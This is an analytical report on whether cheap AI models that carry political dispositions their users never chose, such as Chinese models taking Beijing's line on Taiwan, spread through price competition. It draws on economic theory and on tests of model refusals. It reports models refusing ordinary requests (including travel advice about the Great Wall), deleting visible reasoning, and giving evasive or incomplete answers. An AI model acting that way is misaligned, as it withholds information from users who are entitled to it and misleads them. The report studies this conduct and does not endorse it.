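# How price competition affects the spread of AI models whose values users never chose

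## What it means for a model to carry values its users did not choose

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use such models to answer customers, write software and summarise documents. Every model has dispositions, or lasting tendencies in how it answers or acts, such as refusing a topic or favouring one side of a dispute. The company that develops the model sets them, on purpose or by accident, and sometimes a government tells the company what they must be. The model's users had no say in them and often have no easy way to find out about them. Economists and political scientists have only recently begun to study whether buyers care about this when the model is cheap and works well.

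The American home-rental company Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent, a chatbot that can help guests change or cancel a booking, on 13 different models. "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in an interview reported in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025). He called Qwen very good, and "also fast and cheap". Airbnb also had OpenAI's latest models, but seldom used them in the live product because others were faster and cost less. By the company's own figures, the agent reduced the number of users who needed a human by 15% and cut the average time to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds.

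Alibaba is a Chinese company, and its models tend to give Beijing's position on Taiwan, the self-governing democracy that the People's Republic of China claims as its own. In February 2026 Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about the island to 17 models in Chinese and English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both languages, with answers that called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China". The test was small, Ko is a party to the dispute, and the scoring counts a polite refusal to discuss politics as a failure. Ko also did not test Airbnb's agent, which may never have written anything about Taiwan. But Airbnb chose Qwen for its speed and price, and also got a model that tends to give Beijing's position on Taiwan.

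### How dispositions get into a model

A developer begins training a model by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Whoever chooses the text shapes much of the model's outlook, and can give it tendencies that nobody intended.

A model from NVIDIA, the American chip company, seems to carry values its users did not choose. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt whether the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was true. The model's probability of answering yes was 0.91 when the sentence was written in the Simplified characters of mainland China, 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese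 web documents and found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. A model trained to predict how text continues would pick up that pattern. The gap may instead come from data generated with Chinese developers' models, which NVIDIA lists among its later training material, but its documents do not settle whether that data played a part. NVIDIA had tested for unwanted bias only in English, so its tests could hardly have caught the problem.

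Next, in post-training, developers show the model sample conversations, have people or other models grade its answers, and adjust its weights to make highly graded answers more likely. This stage shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how it handles politics. Ko found what looks like a trace of it in Bolt. When asked in Chinese whether it supported independence for Taiwan, Bolt mostly replied with one sentence saying that NVIDIA researchers had trained it. Ko attributes that sentence to NVIDIA's post-training, because ordinary web text is unlikely to teach a model to answer that way.

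A trained model's weights are a file, but customers usually use a service built around that file. The company that runs the service (the host, which need not be the developer) can add dispositions of its own. It can place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and it can install filters that block certain questions or answers. Ko's February test appears to have triggered such a filter when Alibaba's server returned an error code instead of an answer to "Is Taiwan a country?" The Chinese company DeepSeek had a more conspicuous filter. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, users of its R1 model could watch it write out its reasoning on a sensitive question, stop, delete everything and display a message that it could not answer.

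A host can also push a model in the opposite direction. Ko took a version of Qwen that hobbyists had altered to stop it refusing questions. It still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC. But with a four-sentence system prompt, it scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from −1 (consistent agreement with Beijing's position) to 1 (consistent agreement with Taiwan's).

The difference between weights and service matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify them. Buyers can run these models without the developer's service, whereas buyers of a closed model take the weights and filters together because its owner offers it only through services it controls or licenses. According to ChinaFile, running DeepSeek's model on one's own computer avoids much of the censorship, but some of it is in the weights and is hard to remove.

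In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that American developers "may be unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls". They also worried that customers' data could reach China. Chesky told Bloomberg in May that the lawmakers had misunderstood the technology, that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba, and that Chinese companies had no access to its data (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). He has a good case on data, and the committees' own letter ties that risk to models accessed through a remote service rather than models a company runs itself. But his reply doesn't address the concern about information controls, because a disposition in a model's weights works the same wherever the model runs.

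### Who decides what the values are

China's government sets some of the values in AI models by law, mainly through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how the state makes companies enforce such rules. Under Article 17, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before opening to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. The regulator audits models' answers and can fine a company or shut it down. After a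 campaign in 2025, it announced that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other firms had improved their blocking of political material, so regulation affects both training data and filters.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply only to services that a company offers to the public in China. An American firm that runs Qwen for American customers therefore has no obligations under them. Presumably the rules still influence the model indirectly, because a developer that trains one model for home and abroad has good reason to train it to the stricter standard, and anyone who downloads the weights then gets a model trained to that standard.

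The result may come partly from regulation and partly from training on a Chinese internet that was already censored. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, mostly in both languages. If the training text were the only cause, the language of the question should matter more than the nationality of the developer. Language did matter, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages, and it narrowed on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu take this as a sign that regulation is an important cause, but warn that such a comparison cannot prove it. The NVIDIA case suggests that censored text can produce a fair amount of the effect by itself.

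American developers write most of their rules themselves, and some publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote at length in January 2026, safety and ethics come before helpfulness, and Claude should by default not volunteer opinions on contested political issues. Both documents allow business customers to change some defaults and users to change fewer. Users did not choose these values either. Buyers can at least read the published rules, but those rules describe what the developer intended, and the trained model may behave differently.

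Users on Reddit complain that OpenAI's chatbots will not recite copyrighted lyrics or summarise a novel that mentions suicide, and some dismiss concerns about Chinese censorship for that reason. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that this is a false equivalence, because American restrictions mostly serve safety and are, at least in principle, open to public debate, whereas nobody can appeal against China's. Her argument is a strong reason to judge the two countries' restrictions differently, but it is not evidence that buyers do.

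The American government has also begun to set terms for the AI models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, the government professes to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and the order covers only what federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memorandum that implements the order, gives its two principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. This is largely a rule against concealment, since it allows slant that users can readily see or that developers did not intend. The order's own example of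 an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A neutrality rule that names only one camp's programme is not obviously neutral, and the budget office's summary omits the example.

The policy is in force, and agencies are still implementing it. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It lists what an agency may ask a seller to disclose, including system prompts, filters, changes a reseller has made and any modification "to comply with any regulation" of a foreign government. An exemption relevant to cheap models lets agencies skip the requirements for any model they obtain under a free open-source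 licence, although they are supposed to check it before use.

### The firm, the user and the public

Airbnb selected Qwen, and a guest who uses it to cancel a booking probably doesn't know which of the 13 models is answering. If a chatbot describes Taiwan as a Chinese province, a Taiwanese host may care more about that answer than Airbnb or the guest does, despite having neither selected the model nor used it. Sometimes the person who selects a model also uses it, as when somebody downloads DeepSeek's app. This is rare in business software, where the firm that pays judges the product by measures that its users and the people affected by its answers might not choose.

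Those measures are mostly practical. In July 2026 the committees extended their inquiry to DoorDash, the delivery company. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), acknowledges that firms may choose Chinese open-weight models because they are competitive in capability, cost less, are easier to customise and reduce dependence on a few closed suppliers. None of these reasons involves a view on Taiwan. Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat told ChinaFile that customers are more likely to ask a company's model "Where is my order?" than a question about the Tiananmen crackdown.

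A hidden disposition is one that a buyer does not notice in ordinary use and can find only by testing for it. The same disposition can be hidden from one buyer and obvious to another. A newspaper that asked Qwen for a history of Taiwan would notice it on the first day, while a booking service might not notice it for years. Dispositions can also surface where a buyer would not expect them. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, as a travel company's customers could well do, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions near the site praise Mao Zedong.

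### Using a model and coming to agree with it

People who worry about the spread of a model's values may mean that more firms will run the model, so that more answers carry its slant, or that people who read those answers will come to share its views. Either can happen without the other. A Reddit user who wrote "I would just like some computer plz" had adopted the model and knew about the censorship, but he regarded China's internal affairs as none of his business and showed no sign of taking on the model's views. Conversely, somebody who has never used a chatbot may absorb a slant from an article that a chatbot helped to write.

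Siyi Zhou, who tested DeepSeek's model at the University of Southern California, fears the second kind of spread. She told ChinaFile that people treat chatbots as authorities without realising that some of them were trained on Chinese state propaganda. Pan and Xu suggest that the people most exposed are those who don't already know about a banned subject, because they get a fluent reply with the main fact missing and have no cue that anything is wrong. People who do know about it ask to test the model, and learn little from a refusal. The argument is plausible, but Pan and Xu measured the output of models and not the beliefs of readers. Sales figures don't measure those beliefs either, because they record only the first kind of spread.

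### Putting a price on a disposition

For the first kind, researchers can test whether a disposition reduces a model's sales relative to an equally capable model without it, and how large a discount would offset the loss.

Suppose two models do the same work equally well, but only one has the disposition, and the one without it costs a dollar per million tokens (a token, the unit in which sellers measure and price usage, is roughly a short word or part of one). If buyers split evenly between the two at the same price, the disposition costs its seller nothing. If they split evenly only when the model with the disposition drops to 90 cents, the cancelling discount is 10%, and a seller who can afford to charge 80 cents will take most of the market despite the disposition. The discount can also be negative, because a buyer who wants a particular slant, or has orders to avoid its opposite, will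 pay extra.

The discount buyers demand for a model with a disposition they did not choose depends on what they know. If they have never heard of the disposition, a discount of zero shows only that it is well hidden, so the more useful measurement is how much the discount changes once they are told. Real models also differ in several ways at once. A firm may avoid Qwen because of data security or a letter from Congress and have no opinion about Taiwan, but its refusal would look the same in the sales figures as an objection over Taiwan. The Taiwanese host is not a buyer, so the discount will not reflect the host's objection unless buyers share it.

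Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told ChinaFile that American AI companies will benefit abroad from being American, but that Chinese ones "probably won't be punished for being Chinese". If he is right, the discount buyers outside the United States would want on a model because it is Chinese would be not much more than the premium they would pay for an American one.

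## Economic theory: when buyers punish a fault they cannot see

Economists have studied hidden faults for more than fifty years, mostly in used cars, medical care and hotel bills. Some theories imply that competition exposes these faults, and others that it helps keep them hidden. The outcome for an AI model depends largely on what its buyers know and who bears the loss when the fault causes harm.

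### What a buyer can find out, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after the purchase. Car repair is an example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that the customer still worries after paying the bill, because the mechanic may have charged for work he never did or replaced a part that was fine.

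A model has qualities of all three kinds. Its price per token is a search quality, listed on the host's website. Its speed and its skill at handling bookings are experience qualities, which become clear within weeks. Its position on Taiwan could be any of the three, depending on the buyer. Ko needed only ten questions to find it, so it is a search quality for a buyer who thinks to ask. It is an experience quality for a newspaper and close to a credence quality for a booking service.

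The main obstacle for buyers is knowing which test to run. No buyer can list every subject on which a model might have a slant, and a good result on Taiwan is no evidence about Kashmir. The developer may not know about a slant either, in which case buyers can't learn of it by asking. Most theories of hidden quality assume that the seller knows about the fault and the buyer doesn't, but NVIDIA seems not to have known that its Bolt model answered differently about Taiwan depending on the style of Chinese characters.

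### Why a hidden fault can survive competition

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of their goods. In his example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality in dollars and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is $1. Only owners who value their cars at less than $1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 75 cents to a buyer. If the price drops to 75 cents, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth about 56 cents to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of what it costs, so nobody buys one.

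In the market for models, the equivalent of a good car is a model whose developer took care over its values. Testing for slant in several languages and correcting it costs money. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, both have to sell at the same price, and the careful one can't recover that cost. The owner of a good car would withdraw it from sale, but the developer will keep selling its model because another copy costs almost nothing to supply. It is likely to spend less on testing the next one.

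Akerlof's used-car market collapses because suspicious buyers refuse to pay more than the average car is worth. Buyers of AI models can see much of what they are paying for, such as speed and accuracy, and someone who has never wondered about a model's view of Taiwan has no reason to pay less because of it. Akerlof's argument therefore implies that developers will take too little care over values, but that their models will still sell.

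In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) studied buyers who do not suspect that a firm is hiding something. A shrouded attribute is one that a firm hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Their standard example is the printer, whose ink costs ten times as much over the printer's life as the printer itself. In a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

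Gabaix and Laibson use an example of two hotel chains to explain why competitors don't put a stop to hidden charges. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it at $80 and makes up the difference from guests who spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service that they hadn't considered when booking. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton. Guests who see the advertisements learn to bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. A Hilton room then effectively costs them $90, so none of them moves to Transparent. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In their model, firms can go on hiding the charge as long as the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge itself, which is one half in this example.

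An informed buyer of a slanted model may be in the same position as the informed hotel guest. Suppose two models are equally good, but one has an unwanted disposition and costs 80 cents per million tokens, while the other lacks it and costs a dollar. If the buyer can work around the disposition for another 10 cents, perhaps with a system prompt like Ko's or by sending political questions to a different model, the cheaper model costs 90 cents in total and is still the better deal. A rival that paid to expose the slant would mainly teach its competitor's customers to work around it while keeping the cheaper model.

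The comparison with Hilton fails because the low prices have different sources. Hilton's cheap rooms depend on guests who buy the extras, so if every guest learned to avoid them, Hilton would have to charge more for the room. A slant on Taiwan brings in no money from users, so a developer would have no reason to raise its price if they all found out. In that respect a cheap model with a known slant is in a stronger position than Hilton, but it is in a weaker one if no prompt removes the slant. Gabaix and Laibson find that hotels also hide charges that guests can't avoid, because competition makes hotels return the money through lower room prices. A slant produces no money to return, so an informed buyer has to accept it or leave, and a rival could gain by exposing it.

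Customers learn with experience. Research cited by Gabaix and Laibson found that bank customers pay fewer penalty fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. AI developers can restart the process whenever they release a new version, since what buyers learned about the old one may no longer hold. Independent testers such as consumer magazines could help buyers learn faster, though Gabaix and Laibson warn that non-profit testers are often short of money and that commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Buyers may not know whether to trust a tester such as Ko, whose tests are informative but who is also a Taiwanese politician.

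Even a buyer who learns about a fault may be slow to act on it because of switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, say that a product has these costs if customers buy it repeatedly and find it costly to change sellers. Sellers then compete hard for new customers and charge them more once they are stuck, a pattern Farrell and Klemperer call "bargain-then-ripoff". In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) lists what can tie a customer to an AI model: stored conversations, tools that need permissions and credentials, and libraries of prompts and in-house tests fitted to one model's behaviour.

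Open weights make the price increase in this pattern difficult, because a host that raised its price would lose customers to other hosts of the same model. They give less protection against a change in values, because a firm that has built its software around Qwen will probably find the next Qwen the easiest upgrade, whatever Alibaba has trained it to say about Taiwan. The firm can at least keep using the old weights, whereas a customer of a closed model loses access once the owner withdraws it.

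Switching costs discourage firms from replacing expensive American models with cheap Chinese ones. They also discourage firms that have already adopted a cheap model from dropping it after bad news. They matter least in new projects, which have no existing model to replace. Farrell and Klemperer argue that switching costs can help a newcomer that targets only new customers, because an established firm that must charge everyone the same price is reluctant to compete for those customers by cutting the price its existing customers pay. If that applies to AI, cheap models should spread first in new work.

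### The case that competition exposes faults

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, was much more optimistic. He concluded that a seller who cannot lie does best to tell shoppers everything, because they always assume the worst that his words allow. In his example, shoppers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, shoppers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more.

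Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can leave out facts about his product but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer treats silence as very bad news and the salesman discloses everything. Economists call this unravelling, and it works even when there is only one seller.

By this argument, a developer that kept quiet about its model's politics would lose as many sales as if it had admitted the worst. The American government has come close to creating the conditions this argument requires in its own purchasing, by listing what an agency may ask a seller to disclose. An agency has good reason to suspect a seller who refuses to answer. But models under free open-source licences are exempt, so the agency may never ask about them.

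Grossman also argued that warranties can reveal qualities that are hard to describe. A car dealer can't easily prove that a car is well built, but he can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will infer that a dealer who offers less than full cover is selling a worse car. Where there is no written promise, reputation may work instead. Klein and Leffler (1981) modelled how this works in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, and Rasmusen (1989) sums up the mechanism in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*: customers pay more than the product costs to make, and the seller keeps quality high to go on earning that margin. Akerlof thought that some markets with hidden quality could survive, and pointed to guarantees, licences for doctors and lawyers, and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again.

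The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995, in a passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote and dispute, that a manufacturer has a direct incentive to tell buyers what its competitors' products really cost and to share in the savings. American AI companies have an obvious motive to do this with their Chinese competitors' products.

These arguments all work better for apples and cars than for political values, because everyone prefers more apples. Grossman assumes that buyers are identical and ranks possible qualities by what they would pay. A model's possible positions on Taiwan have no such ranking, because a ministry in Beijing and a newspaper in Taipei would put them in opposite orders. If both buyers reason correctly from a developer's silence, they must reach the same belief about its model, and no single belief is the worst for both. The developer can therefore escape the full penalty, and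 may prefer silence if stating either position would lose it customers.

Firms may have reason to disclose a trait even when customers disagree about it. Gabaix and Laibson note that where tastes and products both vary, firms advertise so that customers can find what suits them. A developer whose customers all lean the same way might well advertise its model's slant. Unravelling is more likely with faults that hardly anyone wants in a model, such as inventing facts or leaving security holes in computer code.

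A buyer also has to be able to check what the seller claims. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is that a product will "make the buyer happy", and a promise that a model is politically neutral is not much easier to check. A developer could publish its model's answers to a hundred questions, and anyone with the weights could repeat the test, but the buyer would still know little about how the model answers other questions. A warranty has the same weakness, since someone must decide in advance which answers count as a breakdown. Open-weight models may come with no warranty at all, as Taboga points out that a file downloaded from a repository provides no legal indemnification.

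Reputation gives a seller a reason to fix a fault only if customers notice the fault and the seller has profits to lose. Alibaba earns nothing directly when an American company downloads Qwen's weights and runs them on its own machines, so it loses nothing directly if that company stops, although a bad reputation could hurt Alibaba's paid services. A Chinese developer also isn't entirely free to correct the fault, because any service it offers to the public in China must follow the state's rules. It could train a separate version for export, but that would cost money and might attract the regulator's attention.

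An American rival that advertises a Chinese model's censorship may lead customers to ask about its own model's refusals, as some Reddit users already do. It also wastes its money if most of those customers can avoid the censorship with a prompt. Such advertising seems most likely to succeed when nearly everyone dislikes the fault, outsiders can demonstrate it and users can't easily avoid it. Outsiders can demonstrate that a model repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, but for many Western business customers this fault may not meet either of the other conditions.

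### A rule for switching

Whatever buyers know or don't know, they still have to decide whether the cheaper model is worth having. Suppose a firm uses an expensive model and is considering a cheaper one with a disposition it did not choose. A simple rule is that it switches when:

saving per period > switching cost per period + (believed chance that the disposition affects the firm's work × harm the firm bears if it does)

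The theories above mostly concern different parts of this rule. If a firm has never heard of the disposition, its believed chance is zero, and so is the last term. Disclosure and independent tests move the believed chance towards the true one, which may be higher or lower than a worried buyer thinks. A workaround reduces the harm, but its price comes out of the saving. The harm also depends on the firm's own values, and is negative for a firm that likes the slant.

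Taboga's figures provide real prices for trying the rule. In mid-2026, running the same set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, cost $5,630.52 on Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and $712.45 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, a saving of $4,918.07. The rest of the example is assumed. The firm has a workload of this size every month, and changing models costs it $20,000 in staff time and testing, which it spreads over 12 months at $1,667 a month.

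That leaves about $3,251 a month. The firm will switch unless it expects the disposition to cost it more than that each month. If it expects a 5% chance each month of an incident, such as an answer that loses it a customer, the incident would have to cost about $65,000 to stop the switch. At a 1% chance, the incident would have to cost about $325,000. After the first year, when the firm has recovered the $20,000, the break-even cost at 5% rises to about $98,000.

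The rule ignores the difference in capability between the two models. Taboga puts GLM-5.2 about five points below the best closed model on the index before July 2026. If the weaker model's mistakes cost the firm another $1,000 a month, an incident costing about $45,000, rather than $65,000, would be enough to stop the switch. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a steady small loss with the same average cost, though a cautious firm would pay extra to avoid a scandal that might ruin it. The result also depends heavily on scale. A firm with a tenth of the workload would save only $492 a month, less than the cost of switching. It would stay with Fable 5 even if GLM-5.2 had no unwanted disposition, so its choice would not show whether it cared about the models' dispositions.

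Under this rule, the firm counts only the harm it bears itself. Suppose an incident would cost the firm $10,000 and cost other people $200,000, because they act on false information or lose business. If the chance of an incident is 5% a month, the expected harm to everyone is $10,500 a month, more than three times the amount that would have stopped the switch. The firm counts only $500 of that, so it switches. Economists call the rest an externality. The firm counts a Taiwanese host's loss only if the host can make the firm pay for it, for example by suing, complaining in public or listing the property elsewhere.

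How a firm responds to the same expected harm also depends on which model it already uses. A firm using GLM-5.2 would give up the $4,918 saving and pay the $1,667 to move to Fable 5, so it would leave only if it expected more than about $6,585 of harm a month. A firm that expects $5,000 of harm would therefore refuse to adopt GLM-5.2, but would keep using it if it had adopted the model before hearing the news. Bad publicity should therefore put off new customers well before it drives away existing ones.

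### What the rule predicts

A disposition should reduce sales more, or lead buyers to demand a bigger discount, where it is easy to see. A newspaper should demand a bigger discount on Qwen than a booking service does, and buyers who have just learned about a slant should demand a bigger one than buyers who haven't. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which business students avoided investment funds with high fees only when the researchers pointed out the fees. If pointing out a disposition makes no difference to people choosing AI models, ignorance can't be the reason they accept it.

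Buyers should also penalise a fault more when they bear more of the harm. A publisher that prints a model's text under its own name has more to lose than a retailer that uses the model to sort invoices. A firm whose chatbot misinforms strangers should care little until it has to pay for the harm, so a new fine or a successful lawsuit should change its behaviour even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

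Finally, buyers should be much quicker to reject a disposition when a substitute without it costs the same. A firm can avoid Beijing's view of Taiwan with a less expensive model than Fable 5. The workload that cost $712.45 on GLM-5.2 cost $639.87 on Grok 4.5, a closed model from the American company xAI that Taboga places in the same class, slightly below the leaders. If switching costs $1,667 a month for a year, as before, a firm using GLM-5.2 should move to Grok once it expects the disposition to cause about $1,594 of harm a month, roughly a quarter of the harm that would justify moving to Fable 5. The firm would still be using a model whose dispositions it didn't choose, in this case xAI's.

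## Laboratory tests: which values the models carry and whether they can be removed

A firm using this switching rule needs to know how likely a model's disposition is to affect the firm's work. Researchers can help by asking many models the same questions and comparing the answers. Most of their tests concern Chinese politics, because they know from Beijing's record of censorship which subjects to ask about. They have far less evidence about slants that nobody has thought to look for.

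### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from three records of what the Chinese government suppresses: events that censors removed from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot).

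When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models hardly refused at all. The rate was 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the highest was 2.8%, for a version of Meta's Llama 2 called "uncensored". The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The results on accuracy are more mixed. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the essential facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Some errors look like evasion. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance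 with the law". Other errors look more like ignorance, such as an answer that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A developer seems to have little reason to train a model to write that, but a model trained on very little text about Liu might make it up.

Of the 145 questions, 30 were less sensitive, covering subjects that people in China can discuss fairly openly, such as regulations and historical events. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on these questions. If weak technology or different customers had caused the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused these 30 about as often as the rest. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in a version older than the *Interim Measures* of August 2023. This is consistent with regulation causing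 refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model and also came out of a university, so Pan and Xu remain cautious about the cause.

Three of the four Chinese models tested date from 2023, and all four have successors. The figures therefore show how large the difference between Chinese and American models has been, but a buyer can't assume they apply to models on sale today.

### The American government's scores

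The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, asks models a set of questions and calculates the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers support. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1 and 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

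Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model supported about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these figures don't show that Kimi was more slanted than DeepSeek V3.1. On the new questions, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. An American firm using either model only in English would get answers that follow the party line much less often than a firm in Singapore using it in Chinese.

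CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also chose to count only Beijing's talking points, so its score doesn't measure whether American models repeat Washington's. But not all of its published results favour American developers. In September 2025 it reported that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but CAISI (2026) reported in May that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

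That evaluation of V4 Pro covers cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but has no score for narratives. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Both reports can help a buyer judge how capable the newer models are, but not how they describe Taiwan.

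### Models from other countries

Some models from outside China also tend to avoid their own country's politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined how 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Buyl and colleagues had collected most of the descriptions for *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, a paper whose title is its conclusion.

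Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but they clustered by the country of the person in question. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen when asked about Chinese figures. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. Noels and colleagues say they usually can't tell whether a developer intended such a pattern, and Google's reasons may have been quite different from those of a Russian bank or a Chinese start-up.

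They also looked for omissions, defined as details that at least 80% of the models mentioned and one left out, such as an accusation of war crimes. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such details. Anthropic's Claude also had a high rate of omissions. This may be partly because both models wrote short answers. The 80% standard is also open to question, because most of the models that set it were Western. For people born in China, the models agreed on an accusation or a point of praise concerning crimes in only nine of 57 cases.

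American models also pick up some of Beijing's views. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data, and evidence that it influences models' answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested mostly non-Chinese chatbots on false claims that favour China. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Meta's chatbot repeated them 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin.

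NewsGuard's results for Chinese chatbots were worse. In July 2025, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reported that five of them failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two audits may not have used the same claims. NewsGuard also counted "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim, although the dispute is about sovereignty, which fact-checkers can't settle.

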